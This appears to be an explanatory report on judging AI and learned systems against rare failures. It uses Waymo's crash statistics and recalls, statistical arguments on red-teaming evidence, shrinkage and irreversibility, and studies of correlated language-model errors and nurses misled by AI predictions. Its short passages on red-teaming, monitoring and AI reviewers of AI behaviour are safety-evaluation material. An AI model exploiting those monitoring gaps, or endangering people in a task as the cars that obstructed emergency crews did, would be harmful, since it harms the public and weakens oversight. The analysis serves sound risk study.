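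An unsuccessful search for failures is stronger evidence of safety when the search is better at separating unsafe models from safe ones. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the campaign doesn't break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because it would fail to break only 10% of unsafe models but 90% of safe ones. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 results without a failure to provide as much evidence, if an unsafe model failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safe model on 1 in 2,000.

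If the campaign would also break 85% of safe models, its failure would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate alone is therefore weak evidence of a campaign's value. Developers can estimate how often a campaign would break an unsafe model by trying it on a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur finds that almost none report the result. Counting the attempts within a campaign as separate tests would also exaggerate the evidence, because an expert who tries 100 prompts, basing each on the response to the last, has carried out one trial.

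Forecasting and searching cannot give assurance about cases unlike any that someone has tested or thought to try. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and real queries came from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a difference between the two distributions that is slight by standard measures can make the forecast for the worst case arbitrarily wrong if the system is used enough. Simulating more fires in Palisades would have improved the estimate of how often the wildfire coordinator failed there, but would not have revealed its weakness on Salamis.

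Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to score queries after a model's release. This monitoring would add new kinds of query to the sample as users sent them, and might show the risk rising before a failure occurred. It would give no warning if the first query of a new kind caused irreversible harm.

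## Driverless cars: safer on average, still caught out by exceptions

Driverless taxis are probably the best-documented case of a learned system that its developers monitor closely after release. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs them in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its taxis have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, yet in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways because they kept driving into roadworks.

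### How much safer the cars are

In September 2026 Waymo announced that over 271 million driverless miles its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The calculation is

expected crashes = human crash rate × miles driven

reduction = 1 − actual crashes / expected crashes

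If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185. Chance could easily shift that count of 185 by 27 in either direction, but the reduction would still be between 79% and 85%.

The choice of human crash rate for comparison adds more uncertainty. Waymo drives mostly in cities with mild winters, so a fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads. Police records also miss many minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are unless analysts correct for this. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports even larger gaps for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists but advises caution about the method. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through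 than data for human drivers.

Hughes was criticising a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The study's rates imply only about 64 Waymo crashes, so the figures for single cities are uncertain. Even so, the average reduction across the cities Waymo already serves may be a poor forecast for the next one.

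Deaths are too rare for a comparison this precise. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that driverless cars were 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars.

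Waymo's 271 million miles are now close to the 275 million that seemed remote in 2016. However, that target assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The 11 billion mile figure matters less now because it applies to a car only slightly safer than a human driver. If Waymo's cars also reduced deaths by 82%, driving 435 million miles would have roughly a 79% chance of showing that they were safer than the national average. But that average includes rural roads where Waymo does not operate, and Waymo has changed its software many times, so no single version has driven anything like 271 million miles.

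Crash statistics also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't end in a crash. If a car drives through roadworks and hits no one, those miles still count as crash-free.

### Closed lanes that three fixes did not solve

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones from the next lane. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), these incidents happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

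Waymo restricted freeway driving again and had installed new software on all 3,871 affected cars by 29 June. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that public freeway rides resumed from late July. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

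Roadworks are rare as a share of all driving, but they are not novel. The fixes may have failed because entering roadworks, which a person sees as a single mistake, is several different mistakes for a learned system. A car that has learned to obey a closure sign on a ramp may still not recognise a row of cones at 65 miles an hour, and correcting one kind of entry leaves others that nobody has seen yet.

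It also takes time to find out whether a fix has worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every 4.6 days, so Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. It would need longer if incidents cluster, as these did, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. The cars run much the same software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next, whereas human drivers' mistakes are more independent.

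California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes two incidents behind the ban. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake. Overtaking slow vehicles when there is room is sensible in almost any other situation, so a system learns little about the exception from ordinary driving.

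Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways nationwide and issued a recall that appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488. Its only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have affected the 82% figure.

### School buses, floods and emergency crews

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, a situation that is neither rare nor novel. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. After Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do in August 2025, some cars correctly stopped for a school bus but then drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

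Waymo noticed the first case through its own monitoring and had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update was completed. The original fault arose because an improvement to one part of the system made another part behave badly in a situation it had previously handled, which is a risk for learned systems with many interacting parts.

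In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going, so the problem was its decision rather than its detection. That day Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes as an interim remedy. Other cars had similar trouble in 2026. One was stranded in floodwater in Atlanta for almost an hour, according to Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Brain Can’t Spot A Closed Freeway*.

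A second recall in November followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed an update on 6 November. Hand signals and blocked views are familiar to the system, but the combination is much rarer.

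Driverless cars can also cause harm without crashing, by obstructing emergency services. Maxwell (2026), summarizing a CNN investigation in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports that officials in Austin said Waymo cars obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March. Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. If a car delays an ambulance, the car's sensors don't record what happens to the patient.

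During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many driverless cars stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do at junctions. Asking for help is a reasonable response to an unusual situation. But the theorems about learners that ask a mentor for help are about how often a single learner asks, and a blackout makes hundreds of cars ask at once.

The table classifies the incidents. The entries are judgements, because Waymo does not publish what its training data contain.

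| Incident | Rare? | Novel? | Feedback on the mistake | Did the first fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Yes | No | Quick | No |
| Police traffic break | Yes | Possibly | Quick | No fix yet |
| Stopped school buses | No | No | Weak, because the cars hit nobody | Apparently not |
| Flooded roads | Yes | No | Quick | Interim restrictions only |
| Officer hidden from view | Yes | Perhaps as a combination | Quick, from a collision | Too early to tell |
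| Obstructed emergency crews | Yes | Sometimes | Poor | Unclear |

Most of these situations were rare versions of something the cars handle every day, and few were clearly novel. In several, quick feedback still did not produce a lasting fix.

### How a fleet gathers rare experience

Waymo has more chances than any human driver to learn from rare events. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles, and has about an even chance of meeting an event that happens once in a million miles. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. At five million, they would meet the same event about five times a week, and a software update can pass what the company learns to every car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes "one in a million" events as something the company deals with weekly.

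The same fleet would still meet a once-in-a-billion-miles event only about every four years. A bigger fleet would meet one sooner, but it would also meet more situations it had never seen. In Feldman's example, doubling the sample reduced the missing mass from 17% to 12%. If a fleet's experience and weekly mileage both doubled, and its situations followed the same pattern, it would meet about 1.4 times as many unfamiliar cases each week. This could partly explain why Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands, a trend described in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

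Simulation gives driving systems experience they don't get on the road. The simplest kind, open-loop simulation, replays a recording. If another car cuts across three lanes and the simulated Waymo brakes, the traffic behind carries on as it did in the recording, even if it drives through the Waymo. In closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react, so the driving system can try braking, swerving or holding its course and see what happens. This makes reinforcement learning possible and lets the system go through crashes that would be fatal on a real road. Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles.

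Waymo's engineers could never watch all the driving its system does, so the company built a second AI system, the Critic, to review real and simulated journeys for illegal, dangerous or uncomfortable driving. This leaves the engineers free to study the most complex cases. Waymo writes that without the Critic, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". Like a reward model, the Critic can miss kinds of mistake that nobody has taught it to recognise.

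Another AI system on board checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Waymo described this safeguard in August, but its cars entered closed lanes again in October. The check presumably cannot reject a path into a closed lane unless the car has detected that the lane is closed.

### Where simulation stops

Waymo accepts that it is impossible to find every unusual case on the road, and uses simulation to discover some of the rarest in advance. However, a person or program must still specify an event before it can be simulated. A program can easily vary the scenarios it already has, with heavier rain, more cones or a more sudden lane change, and it may produce combinations that no engineer would have considered. It is much less likely to produce something that is missing from its data.

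A simulator also has to respond as the real world would. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer on Interstate 280 swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down. If simulated officers let cars overtake them, the system would learn from a simulated traffic break that overtaking works. Similarly, a simulator in which cars could always cross deep water at low speed would have rewarded the decision that led to the recall.

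### Systems without a fleet

Driverless cars are in a better position to deal with exceptions than most learned systems. Thousands of cars gather experience at once, Waymo can inspect a detailed record of each mistake, and most mistakes so far have been harmless enough to learn from. Waymo can also keep its cars away from situations they can't handle. It did this with floods and closed lanes when it had no working fix, though it lost some business as a result.

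A system that advises a government in a war lacks these advantages of driverless cars. The government cannot postpone the war until the software improves, and there is no large set of similar wars to learn from. If such a system advised on ten decisions and all ten turned out well, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. A simulated war would depend on its designers' assumptions about how the enemy would react, which may be what the government needs to find out.

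Such a system might still advise well. A car has to act within a second or two, while an adviser can spend hours on a question, read the history of similar cases and ask for more information. Waymo's most embarrassing failures also came in situations that most people handle easily, so they are weak evidence about problems that people find hard too. The cars' record is better evidence of how long it takes to find and correct exceptions than of how often a different kind of system would meet them.

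Before it lifts the ban, California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can gather that evidence by continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, who can take over before a mistake does harm. A government that faces a decision only once has no comparable safeguard.

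## How to weigh a small average gain when the stakes are high

A government that cannot test an adviser on its own decision may still want one that does slightly better on average. The usual way to value such an improvement is by its expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

expected gain = number of decisions × stakes of each decision × improvement

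The stakes are the difference in value between a good outcome and a bad one, and the improvement is the increase in the chance of a good one.

Suppose an AI adviser raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% on a single decision with a billion dollars at stake. The expected gain is $10 million. Another system that saves an hour on each of 10,000 routine tasks would save $500,000 if staff time costs $50 an hour. The two gains would be equal only if an hour were worth $1,000.

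80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, uses this reasoning to argue for work on how governments and powerful companies make decisions. According to its article *Improving decision making in key institutions*, these institutions affect so much that even small improvements matter a great deal. A later article, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, extends the argument to AI tools for forecasting, checking facts and negotiating.

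The arithmetic is sound, but it requires a reliable figure for the improvement. An average gain as small as one percentage point may combine many small gains with a few very large losses.

### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose an AI system advises a dam's operators each month on how much water to hold back. In ordinary months its advice keeps the reservoir fuller and produces an extra $1 million of electricity. In a rare month it misjudges a storm, and the resulting flood does $999 million of damage.

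If the system gains g in ordinary cases and loses L in rare ones, and the rare cases make up a share r of the total, then

average gain = (1 − r)g − rL

Setting this to zero gives the break-even share:

r = g / (g + L)

For the dam, the break-even chance of a flood is 1/1,000, or 0.1%, per month, so the system is worth using only if it causes a flood less than about once in 83 years. By the rule of three, the operators would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years, without a flood to be 95% confident that the rate was below this level.

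A good record over a shorter period proves very little. If the true rate were 0.5%, five times the break-even rate, the system would lose an average of $4 million a month. It would still have a 55% chance of going its first ten years without a flood, and its records would then show a gain of $120 million.

Using the system at 250 dams for a year would produce 3,000 months of records, but those months would not be independent tests, because one storm can affect many dams. Dams also differ, and a year of mild weather at all of them would provide little evidence about severe storms.

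### Why small gains are hard to confirm

The dam's operators can at least measure the ordinary gain every month. But many important decisions turn out either well or badly, with a lot of luck involved, so it is hard to tell whether an adviser helps at all.

The standard test is to make some decisions with the adviser and others without it, choosing at random, and compare the results. If p₁ is the share of good outcomes without the adviser and p₂ the share with it, the number of decisions needed in each group is

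n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 50% to 51%, each of the two groups needs about 39,200 decisions. A ministry that made 100 major decisions a year would take nearly 800 years to finish the test. A rise to 60% would need only about 385 decisions per group, because the required number falls with the square of the difference.

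A smaller test could easily mislead the ministry. With 100 decisions in each group, chance alone shifts the measured difference by about 7 percentage points in either direction. An adviser that truly added one point would appear to make decisions worse about 44% of the time.

Some methods need fewer cases. Having two advisers forecast the same events removes the differences caused by some questions being harder than others, but a government can't both start a war and not start it to compare the results. Recording how good each outcome was, in money or lives, can also give more information than counting successes.

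For most consequential decisions, the estimate of the average gain has to come from similar decisions that happen more often, such as those in trials of AI advice and forecasting contests. This evidence is useful only if the adviser's skill carries over, which is uncertain when the important decision differs from the frequent ones in ways that matter. The auditors Kahneman and Klein describe were better at checking customers' debts than at spotting fraud, which shows that skill may not carry over even within one job.

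Modest doubt about whether an average gain carries over to a high-stakes decision can turn an expected gain into a loss. Suppose an adviser raises the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point on frequent decisions. On a billion-dollar decision, there is a 70% chance that it would do the same and a 30% chance that it would lower the chance of a good outcome by three points. The average effect is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so the expected gain of $10 million becomes an expected loss of $2 million.

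*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone whose job is advising decision-makers about the future, lists several common explanations for why leaders rarely use formal forecasts, including that a good average record means little to someone making a single high-stakes decision. This reasoning is partly mistaken, because a one-point improvement on a decision is worth the same whether or not the decision recurs. But a leader is right to doubt the record if it doesn't include similar decisions.

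### Shrinking noisy estimates

It is usually better to move a noisy estimate towards what one would have expected without it, which statisticians call shrinkage. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's score more.

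GiveWell, which recommends charities, describes how the website BeerAdvocate handled this problem. The site gave every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With the same formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

For estimates with a known margin of error, the general formula is

adjusted estimate = (prior mean / prior variance + measured value / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

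The prior is what someone expects before seeing the measurement. A variance is the square of a standard deviation. The formula is exact if both the prior and the errors follow bell curves.

Suppose earlier decision aids had no average effect on the rate of good outcomes, and their individual effects had a standard deviation of one percentage point. A test of a new adviser then shows a gain of three points. If the test had 100 decisions in each group, the estimate adjusted for those earlier results is 0.06 points. With 10,000 in each group, it is 2 points.

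Shrinkage matters most when someone picks the best of several options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will usually turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, so chance tends to inflate the top option's estimate more than the others.

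The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example in which three options are each worth zero and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

The disappointment is smaller when the options truly differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to* that paper gives these figures, in units of the standard deviation of the errors:

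| True gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper gave the overestimate for a gap of 1 as only 0.22 because of a simulation error. The corrected table shows that a decision-maker can choose the right option most of the time and still expect too much from it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, similarly argues that choosing the option with the highest estimate may be a good decision, even though the estimate is a poor guide to how much the decision will achieve.

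The problem grows with the number of options. Suppose a ministry tests 20 AI advisers on 100 decisions each, and every adviser has a 50% chance of a good outcome on each decision. The best score will average about 59%, so a ministry that took it at face value would overestimate that adviser by about nine points. An AI system that generates thousands of plans and recommends the one with the highest estimated value has the same problem on a larger scale.

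Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with a prior before comparing them, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". The adjustment can also change which option ranks first, because it shrinks noisy estimates toward the prior more than precise ones.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. BeerAdvocate knows the average score of all its beers, but GiveWell points out that nobody knows how much good charities do per dollar on average, or even whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities or with all charities. A new kind of AI adviser presents the same problem, since there may be no earlier advisers similar enough to provide a prior.

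### When a mistake cannot be undone

When an action is irreversible and new information is on its way, waiting has its own value, so even a precise estimate of the average gain is not enough to decide whether to act now. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this for decisions about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) published a similar result in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

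Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a wild valley to create a reservoir. The project would earn $10 million in its first five years. By the end of that time, scientists will know how valuable the valley's plants and animals are. There is a 50% chance that the reservoir will be worth another $60 million overall, and a 50% chance that it will do $50 million more harm than good.

Building now has an expected value of 10 + 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 50 = $15 million, so it looks worthwhile on an ordinary calculation. But if the government waits five years, it can learn the news first and build only if it is good. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 60 = $30 million, twice as much. This makes waiting the better choice even if the government is not averse to risk.

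Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by waiting. Without new information, the government would still build after five years, for an expected $5 million, so the information is worth 30 − 5 = $25 million. Building now would be better only if the first five years earned more than $25 million. If an adviser raised the expected value of building now from $15 million to $16 million, waiting would still be better.

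According to OECD guidance, this correction applies when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn more. Many business investments meet all three conditions. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* notes that a firm often cannot recover the money it spends but can delay spending it, which makes such investment especially sensitive to risk.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for waiting applies more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. The argument also fails if waiting means losing the chance to act, as it may when a new virus is spreading.

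Irreversible losses also matter when gains compound. Suppose a pension fund grows by 5% a year. With an AI adviser, it would grow by 6% in 99 years out of 100 but lose 70% of its value in the other year. Its average annual return would rise to 0.99 × 6% − 0.01 × 70%, or 5.24%.

Over a century, however, the fund would probably do worse with the adviser. $1 grows to about $131 without the adviser. With the adviser, there is a 37% chance of no crash, in which case it grows to $339. One crash reduces that to $96, and more crashes reduce it further. The average outcome with the adviser is $165, but there is a 63% chance of ending below $131.

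A better measure of long-run growth in such cases is

growth rate = average of ln(1 + return)

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so a large loss counts for more than in an ordinary average. The rate is 0.0488 without the adviser and 0.0456 with it. A loss of 100% has a logarithm of minus infinity, so no ordinary gain can make up for a risk of losing everything if the fund keeps taking that risk forever.

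The trustees can still benefit from the adviser if they let it manage half the money and rebalance every year. The growth rate is then 0.0491, slightly higher than if it managed all of the money or none of it. An adviser that would be harmful if it controlled everything can therefore be useful in a smaller role.

The logarithm is appropriate when each decision affects a large share of everything at stake. A national government that spends trillions of dollars can instead treat the result of a single billion-dollar project almost as a simple addition or subtraction, because losing the money would barely affect its other projects.

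### When many people follow the same adviser

A hundred pension funds could protect themselves from rare crashes by agreeing to share losses. If each had a 1% chance of crashing in any year, an average of one would crash per year, and the other 99 could cover its loss. If the crashes are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than 1 in 10 million.

If all 100 funds follow the same adviser and it makes the same mistake for all of them, the average is still one crash a year. But there is now a 1% chance each year that they all crash together, with nobody left to cover the losses.

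Researchers call this dependence on a common system algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting one crop variety in every field. Kleinberg and Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can reduce the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any single organisation. A trial in one organisation would miss this effect.

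Using different models helps less if their developers trained them on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that several models all make a mistake about the same person. If three lenders train models on independent data, and each model has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant, the chance that all three will reject her is only 0.1%.

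Now suppose the lenders share one set of data and she belongs to a group that makes up 1 in 1,000 people. A set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of including nobody from her group, and all the lenders may then reject her for the same reason. Reducing the chance of leaving out her group to 1% takes about 4,600 examples. Training more models on the same data would not help, because the data would still include nobody from her group. Cohen and colleagues show that training more models can help when the mistakes come from random choices made during training rather than gaps in the data.

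Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors tended to coincide, even when the models came from different companies.

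The same researchers simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the difference is not all error, but applying to more firms protected people less than it seemed to.

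Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probabilities of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rose and fell together exactly. The method exaggerates the similarity because it subtracts the same outcome, 0 or 1, from every model's forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

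It is debatable how much of the overlap reflects a shared weakness. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the measured correlation shrinks sharply, and sometimes turns slightly negative, once the analysis allows for some questions being harder than others. But when the models analysed are similar, a weakness they share can look like a hard question. When the researchers analysed 40 closely related models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added other kinds of model for comparison.

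When AI models fail at the same time, the harm to someone relying on their advice is the same whatever the cause, but the best remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a gap in their data, a human expert or a model with different training may catch the mistake. If the question is simply hard, other advisers are likely to get it wrong too, so it is better to limit how much depends on the answer.

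### Three ways to decide

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about whether to use an adviser with a small average gain. The dam example illustrates where three common approaches differ. Suppose the dam's engineers have simulated past storms and estimate that the system would cause a flood in one month out of 2,000, which is half the break-even rate.

One approach is to count expected value in full. The system would then gain an average of $0.5 million a month, or $6 million a year, so the operators should use it. The best argument for this approach is that refusing a real gain also does harm, even if nobody notices, because the money could pay for hospitals or better flood defences elsewhere. A government that makes thousands of independent decisions will come close to the average overall, so rejecting every gain that carries a small risk will leave it poorer and probably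 less safe.

A full assessment also has to include effects on other people. A negotiating tool may help one side at the other's expense, and a forecasting tool may help an aggressor plan an attack. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people would use such tools to do harm, but guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failures to cooperate. That guess is plausible for many decisions, but it isn't based on measurement.

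For the dam, the main weakness is that the answer depends almost entirely on one estimate. If the true rate is one in 500 instead of one in 2,000, the system loses $1 million a month, and the operators could not expect to discover this from their own records for decades.

Another approach is to discount gains that have weak support. Its advocates can point out that a decision-maker choosing among many promising proposals tends to pick those whose benefits are most overestimated, so the results will predictably fall short of the estimates. Discounting also gives people a reason to gather better evidence. GiveWell objects that without it, a wild guess of a huge benefit would outrank a careful estimate of a moderate one.

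Suppose other dams that kept their reservoirs equally full had two floods in 1,000 months. The operators decide that the simulation is worth as much as 500 months of records. The combined estimate is

(500 × 0.05% + 1,000 × 0.2%) / 1,500 = 0.15%

At that rate, the system loses an average of $0.5 million a month, so the operators should not use it. But if one of the two floods happened because a gate jammed, which has nothing to do with the water level, the combined estimate falls to 0.083% and the system gains about $170,000 a month. The adjustment has made the estimate more reasonable, but the decision now depends on how the operators classify one old accident.

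Discounting can also weaken a warning. GiveWell considers a claim that an action has value X, with a margin of error as large as X. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Shrinking extravagant claims this way is a good defence against a stranger who threatens an unimaginable disaster unless you hand over $10, but it would equally shrink a poorly supported warning of a real, unprecedented disaster. The formula assumes a bell-shaped prior, in which extreme values are almost impossible. Losses from floods, wars and epidemics vary far more than a bell curve allows, so warnings about them deserve a smaller discount.

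The remaining approach is to limit the worst outcome first, then choose the best option within that limit. The operators could set a maximum water level that left room for the largest storm the engineers consider credible, and let the system advise freely below it. They would not need to know how often the system misjudges storms, because its mistakes could no longer fill the reservoir to a dangerous level. This approach is most useful when a loss would be irreversible and the evidence about its probability is poor. Engineers can largely calculate a safe maximum level, whereas finding out how often the system misjudges storms would take centuries of records.

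Suppose the limit reduces the gain from $1 million a month to $300,000. If the simulation's estimate of one flood in 2,000 months is correct, the limit costs the operators $200,000 a month compared with using the system freely. If the combined estimate of 0.15% is correct, the limit leaves them $800,000 a month better off. For this dam, paying a possible $200,000 a month seems reasonable to avoid depending on either estimate.

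Limiting one danger can increase another. If the city downstream gets its drinking water from the reservoir, a lower water level leaves less water for a drought. The operators would then have to weigh floods against droughts, which again requires comparing uncertain probabilities. In a war or an epidemic, every option may carry some risk of catastrophe, so a strict limit on the worst outcome would rule out all of them.

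Where no physical limit is available, people can still keep the power to reject the advice. Suppose the dam had no maximum level, but its operators recognised and rejected 90% of the system's dangerous recommendations. The break-even share would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. If they also rejected half of its good advice, the share would be about 0.5%, still five times the original figure. The benefit depends on whether the operators can tell dangerous recommendations from good ones, which is hardest in rare situations. They are also less likely to notice a mistake if they check the advice with another model that makes the same one.

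## What trials and forecasting contests show about AI advice

Researchers have measured how well people tell good AI advice from bad by giving them similar cases with and without AI help. Forecasting contests instead show how good the advice itself is, in a field where the right answer eventually becomes known.

### How nurses responded to a misleading prediction

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University describe an experiment they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Each of the 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated, on a ten-point scale, how worried they were about each patient. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

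Participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, an AI estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, and both the estimate and the notes. Compared with having no help, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI estimates were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the estimates were most misleading.

These percentages express the change in ratings as a share of the gap between the average ratings for emergency and non-emergency patients when participants had no AI help. If those averages were 7 and 4, a 100% decline would lower the average rating for emergency patients from 7 to 4, the same as for non-emergency patients.

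The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy on their own, so each could in principle have compensated for the other's errors, but participants followed the algorithm when it was wrong. The notes hardly helped, even when the data they highlighted did not support the estimate. Rayo said in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the estimate, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the notes.

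If gains and losses counted equally, then at the midpoints of those ranges the tool would be worthwhile on average unless more than about 36% of its estimates were badly misleading. But a missed emergency usually does more harm than an unnecessary check, and the experiment does not show how often badly misleading estimates would occur on a real ward. Most participants were undergraduates, although Morey and colleagues write that experience does not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

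Badly misleading predictions do occur outside this experiment. *AI models struggle to detect patient deterioration*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study led by Virginia Tech in which models that predict hospital deaths missed 66% of cases with critically abnormal vital signs and other signs of severe decline.

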